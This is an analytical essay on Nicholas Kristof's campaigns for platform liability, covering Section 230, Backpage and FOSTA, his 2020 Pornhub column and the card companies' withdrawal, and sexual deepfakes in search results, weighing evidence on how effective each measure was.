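# Nicholas Kristof on platform liability, Section 230 and the effects of his Pornhub reporting

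## Section 230 and Kristof's campaign against Backpage, 2012 to 2018

Nicholas Kristof is an American journalist who has written a column for *The New York Times* since 2001 and has won two Pulitzer Prizes. Sex trafficking has long been one of his main subjects. He argues that prosecuting the people who commit sexual abuse is not enough, and that the companies that host, find, fund or process payments for the resulting advertisements, images and videos should also be held responsible, if necessary by paying damages to victims. These companies are called intermediaries because they handle content that others made. Kristof first applied this argument to Backpage, a classified-advertising site, then to Pornhub in 2020, and later to search engines and sites that carry sexual deepfakes. In the United States, the main legal obstacle to holding such companies liable is Section 230 of the Communications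 Decency Act, passed in 1996.

### How Section 230 works

Section 230 protects the providers and users of an "interactive computer service", roughly any service that lets many people reach a server. The Congressional Research Service's *How Broad A Shield?* lists businesses that courts have counted as such services, including broadband companies, web hosts, message boards and search engines.

The protection covers only information that comes from someone else. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of material supplied by another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. A service that develops unlawful material itself is also a content provider and has no immunity for that material. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) adds that services remain liable for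 activities unrelated to third-party content. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Suppose a man uploads a sexual video of a woman without her consent, a video site hosts it, and a search engine lists it under her name. She can sue the man because he supplied the video, but she may never find out who he is, and he may have no money. If she sues the video site for invading her privacy, the court will generally dismiss the case because the man is the content provider and her claim treats the site as the publisher of his video. Her suit against the search engine fails for the same reason. The statute, as reproduced by the Wyoming Legislature, includes software tools that "cache, search, subset, organize" content in its definition of a protected service.

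Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Federal prosecutors can charge a site that knowingly distributes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though the woman cannot start such a case herself. Whoever filmed the video normally owns the copyright, so she can usually demand its removal or sue for infringement if she filmed it, but not if the man did.

Congress added a further exception in April 2018 through FOSTA, which came at the end of the Backpage campaign. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §230*, Section 230 no longer limits certain civil claims and state criminal charges that concern sex trafficking. The civil claims arise under the US trafficking statute, the TVPRA, which lets victims sue traffickers and anyone who knowingly benefits from a trafficking venture. The statute defines sex trafficking as a commercial sex act that involves force,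 fraud or coercion, or a person under 18. That definition usually doesn't cover a woman whose former partner posts a private video out of spite.

### Backpage and its investors

In January 2012 Kristof wrote about a 13-year-old girl whose pimp had advertised her on Backpage. She escaped him in Brooklyn by knocking on a stranger's door and asking for a phone. Kristof reported that attorneys general from 48 states had called on the site to stop running adult ads, and that they estimated it earned more than $22 million a year from prostitution ads. Backpage's lawyer, Steve Suskin, replied that the company already cooperated with the police and that one of its tips had led to the rescue of a 16-year-old in Seattle.

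Kristof conceded that pimps might migrate to other sites, possibly overseas, that would cooperate less. He called this "a risk worth taking" because he thought closing a hub should at least reduce the problem. The trade had already moved once, to Backpage, after the classifieds site Craigslist closed its adult section in September 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the audit office of Congress.

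Kristof (2012) next identified the investors in Village Voice Media, the private company that owned Backpage, in *Financiers and Sex Trafficking*, published on April 1, 2012. Goldman Sachs held 16 percent, a stake that Time valued at $30 million. The bank had invested in 2000, before Backpage joined the group in a 2006 merger, and one of its managing directors sat on the board until early 2010. Kristof found no sign that the bank had ever used its position to press for age checks or an end to escort ads. Goldman Sachs told him that it had no influence over operations. On March 30, within days of his first inquiries, it signed an agreement to sell its shares to Village Voice Media's management.

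An investor that fears embarrassment can sell within a week, but the bank's sale left Backpage unchanged because the buyers were the people who ran the site. Techdirt's *NYTimes Columnist Stirs Up A Controversy That Will Only Drive Human Trafficking* (2012) objected that the bank's stake had nothing to do with how the site operated, and that police could use the ads to find the people actually responsible. Kristof had seen the first problem himself, and suggested in his column that the minority shareholders might achieve more by acting together than by "rushing for the exits".

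The company also disputed his facts. Kristof had told the story of "Alissa", and a headline on the accompanying video said pimps sold her on Backpage when she was 16. The company answered that she was 16 in 2003, when Backpage did not exist anywhere, Beaujon reported in *Village Voice Media says Kristof's facts were wrong*. Kristof countered that she was 16 throughout 2004, when the site operated in at least 11 cities, and that the company had challenged only the headline. Critics of his trafficking reporting also cite Somaly Mam, a Cambodian campaigner whose foundation he had promoted. The New Republic recalled that the *Times*'s public editor called on him in 2014 to give readers a full explanation, after reports that a key source had lied.

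Kristof then wrote a column supporting two federal lawsuits by young women who alleged that traffickers had sold them on Backpage as minors. Dickson attacked the column in *The problem with the New York Times’s war on Internet sex trafficking* as a product of the "rescue" industry. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the dismissal of a suit against Backpage because Section 230 barred the claims, although the plaintiffs had relied on the TVPRA. By January 2017 Kristof was backing an amendment to Section 230.

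### The dispute over Google

The amendment was introduced in the Senate as the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, or SESTA. On September 7, 2017, Kristof (2017) accused Google of trying to defeat it. He acknowledged that Google took no ads from Backpage and gave it no money. But organizations that Google funded had helped Backpage fight lawsuits by children sold on the site, and a Google lobbyist had urged House members not to co-sponsor the legislation. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog made much the same accusation.

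Kristof attributed Google's opposition to a "vague, poorly grounded fear" of frivolous lawsuits. He wrote that the bill would affect only those who intentionally engaged in trafficking children, and he cited the support of its sponsors, 50 attorneys general, and the technology company Oracle. He also pointed out that websites already had to try to remove copyrighted material, and that this had not proved a slippery slope. He argued that the law could do as much to protect children as it did to protect copyrights.

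Kristof wrote that Backpage was involved in 73 percent of US cases of suspected child sex trafficking, but the original figure was narrower. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, quotes it from Senate investigators as 73 percent of the child trafficking reports that one organization, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received from the general public. The investigators also found that Backpage had deleted words hinting at a child's age from ads before publishing them, which is much worse than passive hosting.

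Techdirt, a technology-policy site, criticized the column almost line by line in *Shockingly, NY Times Columnist Is Totally Clueless About The Internet* (2017). It argued that Google was not an ally of Backpage, since the company had barred Backpage from advertising on its service and had called for its criminal prosecution, which Section 230 did not prevent. It added that opposition was not confined to technology companies, as the American Civil Liberties Union had also raised concerns, and that Oracle ran no online service that the change would affect.

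Techdirt's strongest objection was to SESTA's knowledge standard, which would make a site liable if it knew that it was assisting trafficking. Techdirt argued that a site that searched for trafficking ads would gain the knowledge that could convict it, so it would be safer not to look. It also rejected the comparison with copyright, arguing that people send millions of false copyright notices simply to silence speech. And it took Kristof's remark that an "occasional frivolous lawsuit" would be tolerable as an admission that the bill would reach beyond Backpage after all.

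Events soon supported Google and Techdirt's view that prosecutors could act against Backpage without a new law. Federal authorities seized the site on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, and used older racketeering and money-laundering statutes to charge seven people who had owned or run it. But a criminal case does not give victims a lawsuit of their own, and Techdirt offered little alternative beyond suing or prosecuting the traffickers. On copyright, Kristof was right that hosts can operate under an exception to Section 230, though people do abuse this one, as Techdirt said. Neither said much about a practical difference between the two laws: copyright law protects a host that removes material promptly after notice, and SESTA offered no comparable protection.

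### What FOSTA changed, and what followed

Congress combined the Senate bill with a House bill, and the result, FOSTA, became law on April 11, 2018. It opened the exception for trafficking claims and also made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributes to sex trafficking. Victims of this aggravated offense can sue for damages. The law went well beyond the bill that Kristof described because it also covered prostitution between consenting adults.

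Prosecutors rarely charged the new crime. GAO counted at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled platforms for commercial sex. Prosecutors charged the aggravated offense in only one of them, in June 2020. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new, could not apply to earlier conduct, and was often unnecessary because the older statutes worked.

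By March 2021 only one person had sought civil damages under the new section, as part of a $26 million claim, and the court had dismissed the case. It was a poor test of platform liability, because one ground for dismissal was judicial immunity. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told the magazine Filter that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years. GAO's count left out TVPRA suits against platforms, which the amendment to Section 230 was meant to allow. Courts had let some of these suits proceed but not others.

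The advertising moved much as Kristof had feared in 2012. Many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers spread across smaller advertising sites, review boards, "sugar dating" services and social media, and no single site replaced Backpage. Backpage had generally answered legal requests, whereas getting evidence from foreign operators could take months or years. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators fell significantly after the seizure. GAO could not determine how much of this was due to FOSTA and how much to the seizure, because the two came so close together.

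Representative Ann Wagner, a supporter of the law, claimed far better results, saying it had shut down nearly 90 percent of the online sex-trafficking business. Reason's *Surprise! The Ban on Digital Sex Ads Didn't Work* reports that a *Washington Post* fact-checker rejected that figure. In 2022, Helen Zeng, Brett Danaher and Michael Smith tested the effects more carefully by comparing US cities that had relied heavily on Backpage and Craigslist's personal ads with cities that had relied on them less. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's summary, *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, they found that the volume of ads recovered, mostly on offshore sites. Estimated sex-trafficking cases fell by 2.5 percent and prostitution arrests rose by 5.7 percent, but neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers found no clear effect on rapes or killings of women. Goldman,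 who had testified against the legislation, treats the study as a test of FOSTA, though it measured the effects of closing two sites. Police records are also an imperfect measure of the amount of trafficking.

However, the same three researchers, with George Chen, later found evidence in FOSTA's favor. They reasoned that if the law made it harder to sell minors, the supply would shrink and the price would rise. In a draft paper, Zeng and colleagues found that prices for the youngest group on a site where buyers review sex workers rose by 7 to 17 percent relative to the rest. This is the best quantitative evidence in the law's favor, but it is indirect. The site did not allow anyone to list an age under 18, so the researchers had to use buyers' guesses about age to infer which people might be minors. Prices can also rise for reasons other than a shortage of victims.

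In 2020, Blunt and Wolf, of the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, gathered accounts from sex workers who said that FOSTA had exposed them to more violence and removed tools they used to keep themselves safe. Online workers bore most of this. The Daily Dot noted that most street-based workers in the study reported no direct effect, because they were already dealing with ordinary policing. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* cites a survey by another sex workers' group, COYOTE RI, which found that 11 percent of participants with no earlier experience of street work took it up after FOSTA. The share was 17 percent among trafficking survivors. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, almost 80 percent of whom had lost an account on at least one platform, payment services included. That figure does not separate closures caused by FOSTA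 from those that companies would have made anyway, and groups that campaign against the law gathered some of the other evidence. Still, the sex workers' reports fit what large companies were known to be doing.

Craigslist is the clearest case of a large American company changing its behavior because of the prospect of liability alone. It closed its personal ads on March 23, 2018, two days after the Senate vote and before the bill became law, which removed lawful ads along with any that traffickers had placed. An operator willing to move its servers to Europe had much less to fear, and a victim gains little from a right to sue a company she cannot bring to court. FOSTA therefore lends some support to Kristof's belief that narrowing Section 230 changes how companies behave, but by 2021 it had not shown that the change would bring victims compensation or reduce their number.

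## "The Children of Pornhub" and the card companies' withdrawal, 2020 to 2021

In December 2020 Kristof applied the argument he had made about Backpage to a far larger company, Pornhub. Anyone could upload a video to the free site, much as on YouTube, and the company counted more than 42 billion visits in 2019. Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, ran more than 100 other pornography sites from Montreal.

### The column and its demands

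Kristof published "The Children of Pornhub" in *The New York Times* on December 4, 2020. He relied mainly on people who had found videos of themselves on the site. Serena Fleites, who was 19, let him use her name. In eighth grade, she had sent private videos of herself to a boy she liked. The boy showed them to other students, and the videos ended up on Pornhub. She dropped out of school, began using drugs and attempted suicide. In *Episode 35* of the podcast by Fight the New Drug, a group that warns of pornography's harms, Kristof recalled that she was living in a car with three dogs when he met her.

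Another woman, Cali, told Kristof that her adoptive family had trafficked her and forced her to appear in pornographic videos from the age of nine. Some of the videos kept returning to Pornhub years after she had escaped. Boing Boing (2020) quoted Kristof's explanation that Pornhub let visitors download videos. Even if the company removed an illegal video on the day someone reported it, anyone who had saved a copy could upload it again.

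Users posted 6.8 million new videos to Pornhub each year. Kristof wrote that the great majority probably showed consenting adults. He said nobody, including Pornhub, knew how many were illegal, because a viewer often cannot tell whether someone is 14 or 18. He had strong evidence that the site hosted videos of abuse, but no estimate of how many.

Kristof did have some evidence of how carefully the company checked videos. A moderator told him that only about 80 people moderated videos for all of MindGeek's sites, compared with 10,000 at YouTube, according to Gizmodo's *Pornhub's Finally Verifying Uploaders*. Pornhub would not comment on the number but said that moderators screened every upload. That is hard to believe if the moderator was right. Pornhub alone received 1.36 million hours of video a year, according to The Next Web's *Pornhub ends downloads and restricts uploads as its reckoning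 begins* (2020). Each of the 80 moderators would have had to watch about 17,000 hours of video a year, nearly twice the 8,760 hours in a year.

Kristof said his complaint was about consent, not pornography. "It should be possible to be sex positive and Pornhub negative," he wrote. National Catholic Register's *Pornhub Exposé Spotlights Pitfalls of ‘Sex-Positive’ Lifestyles* quoted this passage to disagree with it. He asked Pornhub to accept videos only from verified users, prohibit downloads and moderate more. He also argued that search engines, banks and card companies should stop supporting the site. PayPal had stopped processing the site's payments in 2019.

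None of these demands needed a change in the law. Section 230 would have blocked most lawsuits by the people in the videos, but it did not require a card company to keep Pornhub as a customer.

### Ten days in December 2020

Campaigners had been pressing for action against Pornhub since the start of 2020. Laila Mickelwait, an activist at the Christian group Exodus Cry, offered twelve publications an opinion piece calling for the site's closure, and only the *Washington Examiner* took it, according to The New Yorker's *The Fight to Hold Pornhub Accountable* (2022). The piece appeared on February 9 and began the Traffickinghub campaign, whose petition drew more than 2.1 million signatures by Exodus Cry's count. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) met Visa and Mastercard that year and asked them to stop processing Pornhub's payments, according to the Associated Press's *Visa,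 Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). The card companies announced their reviews only after Kristof's column.

Mastercard announced its review on Saturday, December 5, the day after publication. The investor Bill Ackman urged the card companies to withhold payments until Pornhub fixed the problem. Bloomberg News' *Mastercard to review Pornhub ties after column spurs outrage* (2020) explained that card networks do not contract directly with websites. A site instead signs up with a bank, called a merchant acquirer. When Mastercard finds illegal activity, it typically asks that bank to drop the site unless the site adopts an effective compliance plan.

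By Sunday, Visa was investigating too. Pornhub told reporters that it was "irresponsible and flagrantly untrue" to suggest that it allowed CSAM, according to the Associated Press' *Mastercard, Visa investigate Pornhub business relationship* (2020).

On December 8, Pornhub gave Kristof much of what he had asked for. It restricted uploads to commercial "content partners" and to members of its model program, who had to submit government identification. It banned downloads of all but paid videos and promised more moderation. Kristof called the changes significant but said the company had done nothing to earn his trust, according to WORLD's *An overdue reckoning for Pornhub*.

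The card companies withdrew anyway. On December 10, Mastercard ended the use of its cards on Pornhub and said its investigation had confirmed unlawful content there. Visa suspended payments before finishing its own investigation, and CNN (2020) reported that Discover had also withdrawn. American Express already barred its cards from pornography sites.

The following Monday, December 14, Pornhub suspended all existing videos from unverified users. BuzzFeed News reported that the number of searchable videos fell from 13.5 million to 2.9 million in under a day.

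Pornhub gave a different explanation for the changes. It said the December 8 measures came from the work of outside experts it had hired in April 2020 to review its compliance program. The company may well have had a plan ready, but the April review does not explain why it announced the measures four days after the column. Visa and Mastercard had not yet withdrawn, so they can have influenced these first measures at most through the threat of leaving.

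The evidence that the card companies influenced Pornhub is stronger for the mass removal. On December 8 Pornhub had stopped accepting new anonymous videos but left millions of old ones up, and it took those down four days after it lost the cards. Kristof believed that the loss of payments had shaken the company "in a way that my writing did not", and he had little reason to play down his own effect. He told Fight the New Drug about a young woman who had tried for a year to get a naked video of herself off the site. After the removal she wrote to him that she could breathe again.

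However, verifying who uploaded a video did not establish that everyone in it had consented. Gizmodo pointed out that Pornhub had kept one vetted content partner that allegedly lied to women and coerced them into making videos, and had dropped it only after a federal sex-trafficking indictment.

The card companies' withdrawal was also only partial. On December 23, Visa again allowed its cards on MindGeek's sites for professional studio films but kept its ban on Pornhub and the company's other sites with user uploads, according to Reuters' *Visa continues Pornhub ban* (2020). Advertisers could still pay by card for space on Pornhub through MindGeek's advertising arm, and The Logic, a Canadian business publication, found that they were still doing so a year later. Mastercard (2022) ended the use of its cards for these purchases in August 2022, after a court ruling.

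### Where Pornhub's visitors went

In April 2021 Kristof wrote a second column, about XVideos, a Czech-owned rival. In a passage quoted by National Review, he reported that millions of outraged customers had fled there when Pornhub deleted its videos, and that XVideos had "even fewer scruples". He reminded readers of his December warning that punishing one company might simply benefit its rivals.

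Kristof responded by pressing the companies that all such sites depend on. He blamed Google for sending people to videos of assaults. Movieguide's *New Testimonials Reveal Google, PayPal Complicit in Promoting Rape Videos* reports that when he searched for how to commit suicide, the top results were for a hotline, and he asked why Google did not show the same responsibility when people searched for rape videos. After the December column, Google had already stopped showing hardcore pornography sites to people who searched explicitly for CSAM, NCOSE noted. The group also praised PayPal and Mastercard for recent "major moves" to confront their own links with the industry.

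Economists Madio, Mitchell and colleagues measured the migration in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (2025), using daily traffic estimates for pornography sites before and after the card companies withdrew. They compared these changes with those at news, social media and film sites over the same period to remove swings that affected the whole web. Their slides describe a sample of 48 free pornography sites in the United States and seven European countries.

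Traffic to MindGeek's sites fell by 41 percent within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 10 percent at mainstream rivals and by 55 percent at small, loosely run "fringe" sites, but the fringe sites started from a much smaller base. In Madio and colleagues' slides, MindGeek lost 25 to 28 million visits a day, mainstream rivals gained 27 to 43 million, and the fringe sites gained only 6 to 7 million. Most of the audience therefore went to big competitors that had changed nothing, as Kristof said. XVideos listed about 9.75 million videos on December 9 and almost exactly as many a week later.

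The economists conclude that users strongly preferred the removed material. They weren't necessarily looking for abuse, because unverified users had also posted pirated pornography, feature films and a bootleg recording of the musical *Hamilton*. Traffic data also can't show how many abusive videos moved to other sites. The sudden fall at MindGeek is easier to attribute to the events of December than the rise elsewhere, which built up by a little over 1 percent a week and could partly reflect other trends.

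The same research supports Kristof's decision to target Google. Search engines and link-collecting sites sent fringe sites much of their new traffic. MindGeek responded by filing more copyright notices, which forced search engines to drop links to pirated videos on rival sites. A woman filmed by someone else usually can't file such notices. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found a similar movement to neighboring sites after a major site for sexual deepfakes closed.

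Displacement weakens the case for pressure on a single company, but everyone whose video came down still benefited. When visitors leave for XVideos, the 10 million removed videos do not move with them, and any video that nobody saved before December 14 may be gone for good.

### Whether Pornhub was an exception

Pornhub complained that Kristof and the campaigners had singled it out because it was a pornography site. *A Porn Studies Scholar's Plea to Journalists* agrees, calling Pornhub an easy target for a problem that Facebook and YouTube share. The company said that Facebook had reported 84 million instances of child sexual abuse material over three years, while the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that works to get such material removed, had found 118 on Pornhub. ChannelNews' *Pornhub Axes Millions Of Videos* reprinted both figures.

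The foundation's chair rejected the comparison within days. Puddephatt (2020) explained in *Pornhub* that American companies must by law report suspected child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which also has a wider remit than the foundation. The larger number therefore counts a company's reports about its own service, and it rises when the company searches harder. The 118 were cases that the foundation's staff had examined and confirmed between January 2017 and October 2019. The staff could not act if the person shown might be an adult, unless they had proof such as police evidence. Such a count is likely to miss many teenagers, including girls the age Fleites was, and it does not cover assaults on adults.

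However, Puddephatt also gave Pornhub some support. Most of the public's reports about adult sites involved nothing illegal under British law, and the foundation traced most of the CSAM it confirmed to image hosts and file-storage services in the Netherlands. Nothing in its records suggests that Pornhub was the center of the trade. Kristof had acknowledged the scale of the problem elsewhere, citing 12.4 million removals by Facebook and 264,000 accounts closed by Twitter. His better reason for choosing Pornhub was that it combined anonymous uploads with a download button on a site where a sexual video attracts no notice.

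### Card companies as censors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised a more lasting objection. EFF (2020) said the question was how much power payment companies should have over speech, and did not defend Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard have no expertise in deciding what people may publish, and nobody elected them. But a website that both refuse can hardly take payments, so any rule they agree on binds every site that wants to sell something. EFF listed earlier cases in which payment companies had cut off or threatened lawful publishers, including WikiLeaks and the book publisher Smashwords, and warned that companies use this power mostly against people with little power.

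The card companies' handling of Pornhub partly supports this argument. Mastercard decided in five days and did not specify in its statement what it had found or how much. Visa acted on allegations. A court would have had to hear Pornhub's defense and give reasons, which is an argument for the lawsuits that Kristof also favors. But Mastercard was enforcing a ban on unlawful content, and no principle of free speech requires a company to process payments for a site where it has found such content. EFF proposed education, support for victims and prosecution where necessary, but these remedies had not helped the woman who spent a year trying to get her video removed.

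The objection is much stronger when the material is legal, as events at the computer-game stores Steam and itch.io showed in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving both stores because they sold games with scenes of sexual violence. Valve, which owns Steam, withdrew some adult games and added a rule against content that might breach the standards of payment processors and card networks. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve answered that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand.

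No one had filmed a real person for these games, so Kristof's reason for acting against Pornhub did not apply. The chain of intermediaries also made it hard to tell who had made the decision. EFF had predicted this kind of result, but its own examples show that payment companies were refusing lawful customers well before 2020. The games case also can't be attributed to the Pornhub campaign alone. Paasonen's *Porn crusades and affective platform politics* places that campaign within a wider "deplatforming of sex", the removal of nudity and sexual content from online services in general.

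### Performers and the religious right

Performers who sold videos through Pornhub lost customers who paid by card, and some told BuzzFeed News that their income had halved. Pornhub called the news "crushing" for hundreds of thousands of models. The evidence for these losses is anecdotal, but losing card payments would clearly reduce sales. These performers had already shown identification, so they were the people on the site least likely to be uploading abuse.

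Kristof thought the complaint somewhat overstated, because performers also earned money from advertising, which the cards still paid for, and could sell on other sites. He compared their losses to those of people who lost their jobs when the film producer Harvey Weinstein's business folded, and said he was willing to make that trade-off. The comparison is loose because Pornhub survived and kept its advertising business while verified performers lost sales. Removing the videos directly helped victims, while the loss of the cards harmed performers, so the trade-off is real only to the extent that Pornhub would not have removed the videos without losing the cards.

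The removal helped some performers too, because unverified users had been posting pirated copies of their work for years. The New Republic reported that some of them were cautiously optimistic about the December 8 limits, but irritated that the company had ignored their complaints until a *Times* columnist took up the subject. The magazine criticized Kristof for giving performers' losses from piracy a single sentence and for leaving out Rose Kalemba, a survivor who had campaigned against Pornhub and whom he had asked for an interview.

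The magazine mainly criticized Kristof for crediting Traffickinghub and Mickelwait without telling readers that the campaign belonged to Exodus Cry, which wants to abolish the whole sex trade, including lawful pornography. The group's founder started it while he belonged to a Kansas City ministry that opposes abortion and homosexuality, though Exodus Cry denies being affiliated with the ministry. The magazine warned that Pornhub could carry on as before if it could dismiss its critics as fundamentalists. Pornhub tried to do so on December 14, when it blamed "the same forces" that had spent 50 years attacking *Playboy* and sex education.

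Kristof replied that he surely disagreed with Exodus Cry on many things, but saw no basis for calling it homophobic. He defended working with religious conservatives by pointing to the federal trafficking law of 2000 and the American AIDS program, which he credited to similar alliances. Whether the videos existed did not depend on who ran the campaign, and Mastercard said it had confirmed unlawful content for itself. But readers deciding whether to support Traffickinghub needed to know that it wanted Pornhub closed, while Kristof was asking for it to be run differently. Some of his conservative admirers did not accept his distinction between pornography and abuse. National Review praised both columns but argued that pornography and abuse were far more entangled than he allowed.

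The columns also revived the question of lawsuits. Within a week of the first column, Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to let victims of sexual assault, trafficking and revenge pornography sue sites that host the videos. The New Republic argued that the bill was redundant because FOSTA already allowed people to sue platforms over trafficking. Someone like Cali, whose family trafficked her, could sue under FOSTA if she showed that the platform's conduct met the law's requirements. But FOSTA does little for victims of revenge pornography, whom Hawley's bill also covered.

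## Search engines, deepfake sites and the case for lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

In *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views*, published in *The New York Times* on March 23, Kristof (2024) wrote about sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of real people made or altered with AI. He reported that one good image of a face was enough to make a 60-second fake in half an hour, so an abuser no longer needed a real sexual video of the victim.

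### The March 2024 column

Francesca Mani was 14 in October 2023, when staff at her New Jersey high school called her to the office. They told her that at least one male classmate had put a picture of her through a nudify app, a tool that turns a clothed photograph into a fake nude. Boys had done the same to several other girls. Her family went to the police and to lawyers, but neither could offer a remedy.

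Breeze Liu, a young executive, learned in 2020 that a nude video of her, filmed without her knowledge, was on Pornhub. Other people copied it to more sites and apparently used it to make deepfakes, and the material eventually appeared on at least 832 links. Liu came close to suicide, then founded a company that helps victims find and remove such images. Kristof wrote in a newsletter, *Why do we let tech companies profit off nude deepfakes?* (2024), that he had learned the scale of the problem from her.

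Kristof aimed most of his criticism at search engines, because he considered Google "essential to the business model" of deepfake sites. In one of his searches, seven of Google's top ten video results were explicit sex videos involving female celebrities. The same search returned ten out of ten on Microsoft's Bing and none on Yahoo, so he concluded that search engines could avoid such results.

A single query cannot show how often this happens. Kristof did not give his search terms or say whether safe-search filters were on, so nobody can repeat the test, and Yahoo might do worse with other words. NBC News ran a broader check with the filters off, searching for the names of 36 female celebrities together with a word for such fakes. Deepfakes or links to them appeared among the top results for 34 names on Google and 35 on Bing. This supports Kristof's criticism of both companies, but NBC searched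 as someone looking for fakes would, so its results do not show what comes up for a name alone.

No Google official would discuss the problem with Kristof on the record. Cathy Edwards, a vice president for search, said in a statement that the company was developing more safeguards and that victims could already use a form to request the removal of links. Microsoft pointed to a similar form and conceded that "more work needs to be done." Kristof was unimpressed by these responses. The forms require victims to find the links themselves, and Liu would have had to find 832 of them.

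Kristof thought AI companies were less culpable than Google but still not careful enough. He cited Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to fight child sexual abuse, who said developers could make it harder for their models to produce CSAM by keeping it out of their training images.

Kristof favored criminal penalties for deepfakes but wrote that "it's easy to pass a law and difficult to enforce it." He also supported a proposal by Senator Michael Bennet and others for a federal regulator of technology companies. He thought civil liability might be more effective, and predicted that if Congress amended Section 230 so that companies had to pay for the damage deepfakes cause, "they would police themselves." He did not say which companies the amendment should cover, what they would have to know to be liable, or whether prompt removal would be a defense.

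Neither the column nor the newsletter mentions Visa or Mastercard. Kristof linked to "The Children of Pornhub" without comparing the two campaigns, so any continuity has to be inferred from his method, which in each case was to press the companies that abusive sites depend on. He also reused a comparison from his 2021 column on XVideos, quoted by Movieguide, in which he noted that Google gave no instructions for poisoning a husband. The card companies could drop Pornhub without any new law, but in 2024 he sought a different remedy, asking Congress to give victims a way to make companies pay.

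### How liability would change a company's choice

Kristof's argument about incentives amounts to an inequality. A company that cares only about money will act against deepfakes when:

expected damages + legal costs > revenue at stake + cost of policing

To use invented figures, suppose deepfakes harm 1,000 people a year and a court would award each of them $150,000. If Congress amended Section 230, each victim might have a 10 percent chance of successfully suing a large search engine and collecting the money, but only a 0.1 percent chance of doing so against an anonymous site abroad.

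| Invented yearly figures | Search engine, Section 230 unchanged | Search engine, Section 230 amended | Anonymous offshore site, Section 230 amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | $0 | $15 million | $150,000 |
| Legal costs | $500,000 | $5 million | $0 |
| Revenue at stake | $2 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Cost of policing | $10 million | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Does it pay to act? | No ($0.5 million against $12 million) | Yes ($20 million against $12 million) | No ($150,000 against $1.2 million) |

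The amendment changes Google's decision because Google has a known address and money to pay. The offshore site can ignore the lawsuit. It would have a reason to act only if a victim's chance of collecting rose above 0.8 percent, eight times the figure assumed here.

Liability for search engines could still hurt the site indirectly. One leading deepfake site got 60 percent of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. If the site in the example lost 60 percent of its visitors and its revenue fell in proportion, it would take in $400,000 a year. Some operators would then give up, as Kristof predicted, but a site that is cheap to run could carry on.

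The same arithmetic can also lead a company to remove too much. Suppose someone reports a video, and the link to it earns a search engine 10 cents but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the company $150,000 in damages. Keeping the link has an expected cost of $150. Removing it costs 10 cents, and paying someone to check the video first might cost $5. The cheapest choice is to remove the link unchecked, even if 999 out of 1,000 such videos are lawful. The company has little legal reason to consider a performer who loses her audience this way, because Section 230 also protects companies that remove material in good faith.

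### An experiment on X

Copyright law already puts hosts under this kind of pressure, since a host that ignores a valid notice risks paying damages. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this to test whether legal risk changes what a company does. They generated nude images of five fictional women and checked that the faces matched no real person. They made 50 posts on X from ten new accounts and reported every post while posing as the women. In half the reports they claimed copyright, and in the other half nonconsensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibited.

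X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours but removed none of the other 25 in three weeks. It temporarily suspended the five accounts named in the copyright reports. The other five accounts faced no consequences, although X's policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the reports differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright reports contained a longer, formal statement, and the nudity form asked for official identification. X also handled all the copyright reports about each woman within minutes of each other, so it probably made closer to five separate decisions than 25. An image that about eight people had viewed may also have seemed less urgent than one spreading quickly. Still, X had a rule against these images and did nothing about them until someone invoked a law, which is what Kristof's argument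 predicts.

The experiment also lends some support to the worry about over-removal. X took down 25 images on the word of five copyright owners who did not exist. Qiwei Li, the lead author, thinks that legal pressure works but asks "what else might come down along with it," according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

### Google's changes and the attorneys general's letters

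Google acted within months of the column, without any change to Section 230. In May 2024 it confirmed that it was lowering deepfake sites in its search rankings, after months of lobbying by victims and advocates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's report that US search traffic to the two largest sites had "plummeted" since April.

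Google announced further changes on July 31. Higham (2024), a Google product manager, wrote in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* that when a victim got a fake removed, the company would also look for duplicates and try to filter explicit results from similar searches about her. It would also demote sites from which it had removed many fakes. Higham said that changes made that year had cut exposure to explicit images by over 70 percent in searches for such fakes of a named person. This is Google's own figure, and it covers images, whereas Kristof had counted videos.

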